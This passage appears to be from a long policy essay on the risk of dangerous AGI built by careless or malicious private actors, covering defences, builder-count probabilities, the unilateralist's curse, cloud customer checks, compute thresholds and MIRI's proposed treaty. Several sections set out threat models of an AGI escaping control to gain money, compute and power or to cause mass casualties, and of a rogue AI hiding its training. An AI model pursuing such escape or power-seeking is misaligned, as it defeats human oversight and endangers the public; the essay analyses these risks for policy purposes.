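Christiano therefore thinks the search for a single pivotal act is a mistake. Careful developers could reduce the danger in smaller ways by using their AIs to speed up alignment research (work on getting AIs to pursue the aims their builders intended), give governments convincing evidence of the danger, and use up the "free energy" that a hostile AI would need to grow, such as easy profits and poorly protected computers. Christiano adds that a company able to destroy the world's GPUs could also dictate terms to every government, and that governments would treat it as a threat to their existence.

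Better alignment research would make a careless builder's AGI safer only if he applied the research, and he might not if doing so added six months to the project. The research wouldn't make a malicious builder's AGI any safer for other people.

Gradual progress doesn't guarantee that useful abilities will come before dangerous ones, either. AI might help someone make a pathogen years before it could do much to speed up vaccine production. People in Christiano's gradual world would then have plenty of warning but no adequate defence. His answer is more convincing for an AGI that needs money and computers to grow than for one that could do enormous damage with what it already had.

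### What a careful leader could do

Karnofsky (2022), in *Racing through a minefield*, argues that a careful developer may cause a catastrophe itself if it moves too fast, or be overtaken by someone less careful if it moves too slowly. He separates this dilemma from the problem of making an AI safe, because someone may still deploy a dangerous system after others have learned how to build a safe one.

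A careful leading developer can do more than race or wait. It can test its own models for dangerous abilities and show others the results, which gives them a reason to slow down. It can share its safety methods but keep secret the methods that make models more capable. It can also try to agree with its rivals not to race. Once it has a system it believes is safe, it can quickly deploy that system to repair weaknesses that a careless developer's AI might exploit.

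Some of these options conflict. Publicly demonstrating that a model can do something dangerous also shows everyone that the ability is achievable. Offering a strong defensive model to thousands of organisations protects more of them but gives rivals more chances to distil the model. The leader also needs to stay ahead without cutting its own safety work, which is harder when the nearest follower is three months behind rather than three years.

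A pause among the leaders has a similar weakness. Pilz and colleagues note that it works best while few actors have the dangerous ability, because more actors gain it as costs fall. If the leaders paused for two years and training costs fell tenfold a year, a model that cost $1 billion to train at the start would cost $10 million by the end. The pause would still be worthwhile if the leaders spent it on defences, but they would have more people to defend against when it ended.

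### Relative and absolute capability

These defences help more when an AGI has to outperform its opponents to do harm than when it only has to be good enough at a task. A trading system makes money only if it beats other traders, but a pathogen designed with an AGI's help would be just as infectious even if someone else had a smarter AI.

Suppose a careless builder tells his AGI to make as much money as it can and spend the profits on running more copies of itself. Every day the market contains 1,000 pricing errors, each worth $1,000 to whoever trades on it first. With no strong competitors, the AGI makes $1 million a day, enough to rent more than 8,000 chips around the clock at $5 an hour each. If stronger systems get to 99% of the errors first, it makes $10,000 a day, enough for about 83 chips. Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to dominate this kind of competition even if they are only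 slightly better. Taking these profits first is one way stronger systems can limit a weaker AGI's growth.

The AGI could still do damage by trading badly. In 2012 a software fault made the trading firm Knight Capital buy and sell shares it didn't want, and the firm lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. But most of the loss fell on Knight. Stronger systems would make it harder for such a mistake to spread, since they could quickly buy the underpriced shares and sell the overpriced ones.

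Computer security also depends on relative capability, though less strictly. Suppose a widely used program has 100 serious flaws. The defenders' model finds 90 of them, and an attacker's weaker model finds 60. If both models find the easiest flaws first, the defenders have already found all 60 and the attacker has nothing to use. If the models find flaws independently of each other, the attacker finds about six of the ten that the defenders missed, and one may be enough to get in.

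The defenders also have to get the repairs to users. If a fifth of the machines haven't installed them, the attacker can use all 60 flaws on those machines, however good the defenders' model is. So a strong lead helps a lot with systems that update automatically, but much less with an old machine that nobody maintains. Leaders can also afford to run many more copies of their model to look for flaws and watch for intruders.

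Against a pathogen, a stronger AI helps the defenders only if it speeds up the slow parts of the response. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and Moderna settled on its vaccine's design two days later. Testing and manufacturing then took until December, when American regulators authorised the vaccine.

In a faster response, a vaccine might take 100 days while the number of people infected doubles every week. If 100 people were infected at the start, about 2 million would be by the time the vaccine was ready. An AI that cut the design work from two days to two hours would reduce that only to about 1.6 million. Halving the whole response to 50 days would reduce it to about 14,000, but that would require faster trials, factories and deliveries, which depend on much more than intelligence.

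Pilz and colleagues accept that superior models may not be enough in biology, since even a very capable AI may not easily find a cure for something a weaker one helped to make. They suggest defences that don't depend on having the better AI, such as controls on laboratory equipment and checks by companies that make DNA to order. Such measures can work against a strong AGI too, because its owner still needs materials. But they have to be in place before the attack and cover nearly all suppliers.

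An AGI that escapes its builder's control could try to gain power or to kill large numbers of people. To gain power, it would need money, computers and people's cooperation, and stronger systems can compete for those or protect them. To kill people with a pathogen, it may need very little that anyone else is guarding. If stronger systems already exist, that is therefore a good reason to worry less about a small group's AGI taking over the economy, but only a weak reason to worry less about mass killing.

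### How the number of builders matters

Bergal thought AGI was much more likely to end in disaster if more than a small number of well-resourced actors could create it. A simple formula shows how quickly the risk can grow. Suppose N actors are able to build an AGI, and each has a chance p of building one recklessly or in order to do harm. The chance that a particular actor doesn't is 1 − p, so the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance P that at least one does is:

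P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

| Able actors, N | p = 0.01% | p = 0.1% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 500 | 5% | 39% | 99% |

If each actor has a 0.1% chance (p) of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk (P) is fairly low with five actors but not with 500, even if all of them are equally careful. When P is small, making every actor ten times more careful reduces it about as much as having a tenth as many actors.

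P is the chance that somebody builds such an AGI, not the chance of a catastrophe. To allow for defences, let d be the chance that a reckless or hostile AGI gets past them. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then:

1 − (1 − pd)ᴺ

If p is 0.1%, N is 500 and the defences stop nine out of ten such systems, then d is 10% and the result drops from 39% to 5%. Where harm depends on relative capability, stronger leading systems can lower d while falling costs raise N, so the total risk may not rise. For a pathogen, d stays high unless people have built physical defences, and every new actor adds to the danger.

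The formula only holds if the actors' decisions are independent, which is unlikely. Many small groups might start from the same downloaded model and use the same safety test. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the test has a hidden fault. If it does, each group has a 1% chance of building something dangerous, and otherwise none of them does. Each group's overall chance is still 0.1%. But with 500 groups, the chance of at least one dangerous system is only about 10%, compared with 39% if they were independent. The bad case is worse, though, because if the test is faulty, about five groups on average will build a dangerous AGI, perhaps at around the same time.

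One actor's decision can also affect the others. A small accident might frighten the remaining builders into being careful, or persuade a government to step in. A rival's success might instead make them hurry. Later actors are also probably unlike the first few, which are large companies with a lot to lose. The later ones may include people whom no investor or employer would have trusted with such a project, which would make p rise with N.

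### When everyone means well

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe a related problem that they call the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each must judge whether it would do more good than harm. If each acts on his own judgement, the action happens as soon as one of them thinks it is worthwhile. The decision therefore falls to the most optimistic person, who is quite likely to be wrong.

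Suppose that switching on a new AGI would do $1 billion more harm than good, but nobody knows this. Several well-meaning laboratories, all equally good at judging, each estimate its net benefit. Their estimates are centred on the true figure, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of $1 billion, so each laboratory has a 16% chance of concluding that the AGI would be beneficial. If five laboratories could switch on such a system and decide separately, the chance that at least one does so is 58%. With ten laboratories, it is 82%.

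Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should give some weight to what the others would do, even if they disagree. The five laboratories could agree to go ahead only if a majority was in favour, which would reduce the chance of a mistake from 58% to 3%. If they can't talk to one another, each can at least ask why no one else who could have gone ahead has done so. The drawback is that they will sometimes reject a good idea that only one of them has recognised.

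This advice is harder to follow when there are many possible builders. Most people who could afford to train a model like Trinity Large have probably never thought about it, so their not having done so is weak evidence about whether it is wise. A vote also gives little protection if all the laboratories rely on the same faulty safety test. And the advice won't stop someone who knows that his AGI would do more harm than good and wants it to.

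### Aum Shinrikyo

For malicious builders, p is probably very small, but Aum Shinrikyo shows that it isn't zero. The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, taught that an apocalyptic war was coming, and its members set out to make weapons that could kill on a huge scale. Another well-funded group, al-Qaeda, tried to develop anthrax as a weapon before 2001.

There are too few cases to estimate a reliable rate. If 10,000 private groups had comparable wealth in recent decades and only one tried to commit mass murder with such weapons, p would be 0.01%, and the chance of at least one such builder among 500 would be about 5%. The 10,000 is a guess, and groups that gave up early may have gone unnoticed. People who seek out an AGI that no vendor controls may also be more dangerous than rich groups in general.

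Aum's technical record was poor. In 1990 its members tried to spread botulinum toxin around Tokyo, apparently without making anyone ill. In 1993 they sprayed anthrax from a rooftop in the city, but later genetic tests showed it was a strain used in animal vaccines, and nobody is known to have died. The cult planned to make about 70 tonnes of the nerve agent sarin but never came close. It released a smaller amount in the city of Matsumoto in 1994, killing eight people. For the subway attack the following year, the cult hurriedly made an impure batch, which its members released by puncturing plastic bags with umbrellas.

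Many more people would have died if the Aum cult had been better at making biological and chemical weapons. An AGI could do the work of a skilled microbiologist or chemical engineer, so it might have noticed that the cult had the wrong strain or found out why its factory wasn't working. It couldn't have supplied the materials or stopped people from being careless. Aum's own scientists knew a good deal, yet the cult failed at much of what it tried, which suggests that good advice would have solved only part of the problem.

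A group with Aum's record would probably also fail to pretrain an AGI, which requires months of careful engineering. If the group downloaded one instead, it would still have to make the weapon, but with far better technical help than Aum had, and it might need to succeed only once.

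## Would anyone notice, and could anyone stop it?

A government has to learn of a dangerous private project before it can stop it. Outsiders would see almost nothing unusual in someone adapting a downloaded model on one rented server, because thousands of companies do the same for ordinary reasons. Pretraining is more visible because it takes many chips, a building with enough electricity, and people who know how to run the training, and the builder usually gets most of these from someone else.

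### Where a training project shows

A few companies, chiefly Nvidia, design nearly all the advanced AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them. These companies know who placed each order, but the buyer is often a cloud company or a server maker, so the sales records may not show who ends up using the chips. The cloud company knows who pays for each account and how many chips each customer rents.

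Only big projects use enough electricity to be noticed. Arcee's 2,048 chips and their cooling probably drew about 4 megawatts, roughly what 3,000 American homes use. An existing data centre can supply that much, and the power company would have no reason to ask about it. The 100,000 chips that xAI first installed in Memphis needed roughly 150 megawatts, and nobody can arrange that much power without getting permits and attracting local attention.

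Outsiders can judge how large a project is from its chips and electricity use, but only the people working on it are likely to know what it is for, and a project that relies on AI agents needs few people.

### What a cloud company could check

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) suggests that governments use cloud companies roughly as they use banks, which must identify their customers, keep records and help prevent illegal transfers. Cloud companies would protect customers' models from theft, record how much compute each customer uses, verify who customers are and what they are running, and cut off those who break the rules.

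A cloud provider can learn much about what a customer is running without access to the customer's code. It can estimate the total FLOP from the number of chips billed and the hours they ran. Network traffic and power use help show whether the chips are working on the same job, and whether that job is training a model or running one.

But the provider can't see what the model is learning. A model for designing drugs and one for designing nerve agents could use the same number of chips for the same number of weeks. Some recent chips have a protected area that could let a customer prove a fact about a run, such as which data went into it, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues note that nobody had fully tested this in commercial use, and it would need the customer's cooperation. For now, a provider mostly has to judge a project by who the customer is.

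They would limit these checks to customers working at the frontier, which keeps the burden on everyone else small. The threshold in the American rules they discuss was 10²⁶ FLOP, about 75 times the compute used to train Trinity Large. A builder with Arcee's budget would therefore not face these checks unless governments set the threshold much lower.

### Where customer checks stand now

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed some of these checks in January 2024. Its draft rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign customer and report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Respondents to an earlier consultation had told the bureau that providers normally asked for an email address and a payment method before opening an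 account, and had no common standard beyond that.

The draft covered only foreign customers. Under the executive order behind it, American developers were to report their own large training runs, and Heim and colleagues wanted cloud companies to check those reports. They also pointed out that the government had no explicit authority to make a provider stop a foreign customer's run on the grounds that someone might later misuse the model. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, supported the draft's aim but argued that its measures would be ineffective.

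The rule seems never to have become final. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* as proposed but not enacted, though its summary is based on a copy from March 2025. President Trump revoked the order behind the AI reporting requirement in January 2025.

A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule is meant to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to avoid existing restrictions on American chips (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre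 that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country.

An H100 counts for 15,824 of those units, so the limit is about 758 H100s. That many chips running at half their peak speed could repeat Trinity Large's training run in about six weeks. The rule therefore covers projects far below the frontier, but only for customers connected to certain countries. An American or German with no such connection could rent ten times as many chips without triggering this limit.

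The rule also requires suppliers to ask whether a foreign data centre serves companies from the restricted countries. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. But Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule also formally cancels the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including its export control on the weights of advanced models. The government had already said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

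None of these measures requires a cloud company to find out why an American customer wants 2,000 chips for a month. A company may ask anyway, to protect its reputation or make sure it gets paid.

### Which laws reach a small builder?

Laws on frontier AI mostly use training compute, revenue or both to decide which developers they cover. The table applies them to a firm with little revenue that trains a model with 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as Arcee did:

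| Law | What triggers it | Does it reach this firm? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic duties | Roughly 10²³ FLOP, for a model that generates text, speech, images or video | Yes, if the firm offers the model in the EU |
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" duties | Presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Not automatically, since the run is about eight times too small |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | No, since the run is about 75 times too small |
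| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Above 10²⁶ FLOP, with the main duties above $500 million in revenue | No |
| Illinois' SB 315 | More than $500 million in revenue | No, because the firm earns too little |

Only the European law still imposes duties specific to AI models on the firm. It must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The first two duties do not apply if it releases the model under a free and open licence. None of the four would do much to stop a dangerous project, though the documentation would help investigators afterwards.

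The 10²³ figure comes from the European Commission's guidelines and is an indication, not a strict limit. The 10²⁵ figure creates a presumption of systemic risk, which a developer can contest, and the Commission can also designate a model below it that is just as capable. Developers of designated models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The Commission could therefore impose these duties on a small firm with an unusually capable model, but only if it knew about the model.

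Someone who adapts a downloaded model is even less likely to have duties. Under the guidelines, they count as the provider of a new model only if their changes use more than about a third of the original training compute. For a model the size of DeepSeek V3, that would be about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly as much as Trinity Large's whole training run. V3's own post-training used about 0.2% of its training compute.

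The American laws would apply to a billionaire who paid for a training run as large as Grok 4's. Under SB 53, anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP must publish a report before releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A developer whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeds $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. These extra duties might therefore apply to a founder who controls a large business, even if his laboratory sells nothing, but probably not to someone who inherited a fortune and owns no large company.

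The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers who had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on compute for such models. The state later replaced this with the revenue test, in line with California. The original test was better suited to covering private builders, because a billionaire's spending on training is a much better indicator of the danger than his laboratory's revenue. But it would not have covered Arcee either.

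SB 53 also protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but only at developers above the 10²⁶ threshold. An engineer on a smaller project has to rely on general whistleblower laws, which mostly protect people who report something illegal. An engineer who reports a reckless but lawful project may have no protection.

### Why a fixed threshold covers less each year

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP stays the same until somebody amends it, while the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. The formula for a builder's wait also gives the time until a capability needs less compute than the threshold, with the threshold substituted for the builder's budget. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 50 times the threshold. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, developers could match Grok 4 while staying below the threshold about 3.6 years after its July 2025 release, in early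 2029. If it falls tenfold a year, they could do so in the spring of 2027.

This may not matter if the law is meant only for the most capable models of its day. By 2027 Grok 4's abilities will be commonplace, and defenders will have had time to prepare for some of them. But if a 2028 model can help someone make a pathogen, a cheaper 2031 model with the same ability will be about as dangerous, even though it is far from the frontier and below the threshold.

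To keep covering the same capabilities, legislators would have to lower the threshold just as fast. If the EU's threshold fell tenfold a year, it would be 10²² FLOP after three years. A run of that size takes about 5,600 H100-hours at half of peak speed, or roughly $11,000 at $2 an hour. University groups and start-ups can easily afford that for a translation model or a tool for summarising medical records. A year later the threshold would be 10²¹ FLOP, which would cover the model that Vergnes trained for $998. Regulators would then have to review a huge number of harmless projects to find a dangerous one.

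Kembery describes how automation could make this worse. If frontier models become good at improving algorithms, the largest laboratories' progress will reduce the compute everyone else needs, and thresholds will go out of date faster. He suggests paying more attention to who can obtain powerful models, to smaller and scattered computing resources, and to keeping dangerous methods secret, but he warns that these measures have drawbacks and limits too.

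Heim and colleagues would consider other signs of danger alongside total compute. For example, a model trained on biological sequences, or one that can act with little supervision, might deserve scrutiny at a much lower level of compute than a chatbot. This seems more promising than lowering one threshold for everything. But a cloud company would have to look at a customer's data to check for biological sequences, which it doesn't have to do to count chips.

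### MIRI's proposed agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose limits much lower than those in any of these laws. Their draft, written for MIRI, would have the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, which they think could take decades. It would divide training runs into three groups:

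| Size of training run | Treatment | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Vergnes's $998 model |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it | A run half the size of Trinity Large's |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine | Trinity Large, DeepSeek V3 |

The draft would also require owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a registered, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect few hobbyists. Scher and colleagues chose this threshold to fit the training limits. Running at half their peak speed in a fast, low-precision number format, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

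The coalition would also prohibit research that makes general AI more capable, and would use interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, so the clusters that inspectors have to watch would shrink just as fast. Eventually an ordinary home computer could be dangerous, and they don't want governments to monitor those. They think the research ban is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work.

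Scher and colleagues accept that this would mean people going without useful AI, companies and financial markets losing money, and the United States giving up its lead. They think a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these losses. Much of the disagreement is about that number and about what else might work. Somebody who thinks the chance is one in a thousand, or who expects gradual improvements in defence to be enough, could reasonably find the losses far too great. Scher and colleagues answer that some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, may be cheap to carry out and almost impossible to defend against.

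Limits on computing power are harder to enforce for small clusters. Scher and colleagues think that inspectors could easily find data centres with 100,000 H100s and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Their own limit is only 16. It would still deter law-abiding companies and make large purchases suspicious, but nobody could be confident that every cluster above it had been registered.

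A training method that needs far less compute would cause more trouble. Byrnes estimates that a human upbringing involves 10²⁴ FLOP of computation, which is exactly where the prohibition begins. If the brain argument is right, training an AGI might need no more compute than the largest run inspectors may approve. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would fail if such a method succeeded, which is another reason they want to restrict research.

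Restrictions also can't undo what developers have already published. By one count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and many of these are open-weight. The draft would let people keep using these models but prohibit more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on them. That limit is about 15 times the compute DeepSeek used to post-train V3, so it would prevent extensive retraining but allow most ordinary changes.

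Another objection is that the agreement would concentrate power in governments. Inspectors would see companies' training code and data, officials would track researchers, and the US and Chinese governments could each veto any change to the rules. A government could use these powers against its critics. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, since between one and ten people could end up controlling an obedient superintelligence built by a company. To limit abuse, they suggest narrow legal powers, oversight by several countries and public reporting. Their reply is persuasive if superintelligence is close, but if it is far away or never comes, people would live under the extra surveillance for decades and get little in return.

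Scher and colleagues admit that in 2025 neither government was worried enough to sign such an agreement. They therefore propose building up to it in stages, starting with exchanges of information.

### Can a large run stay secret?

The forum post *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI* argues that an AI in hiding would become easier to detect if it carried out a large training run. A commenter objected that large runs are already easy to keep secret, since outsiders know no details of those at Safe Superintelligence or Thinking Machines, two well-funded American start-ups. The author replied that the companies renting out the data centres presumably know who their customers are.

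Both can be right, because they mean different things by secrecy. The public knows that these two companies exist, who founded them and roughly how much they have raised, but not what they are training or how well it works. They show that a laboratory can hide its methods and results, but not that it can hide a large project from its suppliers or from a government that is looking for one.

AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* makes a similar distinction. The author guesses that companies have a new capability for three to nine months before they announce it, and expects the first AGI to stay secret from the public for at least some months. He doubts that it would stay secret from rival states. The Manhattan Project hid the atomic bomb from most of the US Congress, but Soviet spies found out. He therefore wants companies to promise to publish what their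 best internal models can do, and to let thousands of outside researchers examine them. This might work for a laboratory that cares about its reputation or fears the law, but a malicious builder wouldn't make such a promise.

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate clusters above a certain size, and are unsure about a smaller size. The cluster that trained Trinity Large, about as powerful as 4,700 H100s, falls between the two. A frontier run uses far more chips, so a state that was looking would very probably notice one. But as training becomes more efficient, the cluster needed for a given capability will shrink towards sizes that states may not find.

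### From noticing to stopping

Even a government that finds a project may not be able to stop it. Helping to plan a mass killing is a crime almost everywhere, so the police can arrest a malicious builder if they have evidence of what he intends. But he has good reason to keep the project small and tell nobody, and the police can't infer his aims from the number of chips he rents.

A careless builder is much easier to find because he raises money, hires engineers and announces his results, as Arcee and Mirendil did. But he probably isn't breaking any law, so officials have little basis for stopping him before something goes wrong. His cloud company could cancel the contract faster than most governments could act, but it would lose a customer.

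Governments can sometimes act fast with powers meant for other purposes, as the US government did when it used export controls against Fable 5. That worked because Anthropic was a known company that still held the weights and was willing to obey. Cutting off a private builder's chips would also stop him while his model was still in training. Once he had a finished copy, the authorities would have to find every machine it could run on.
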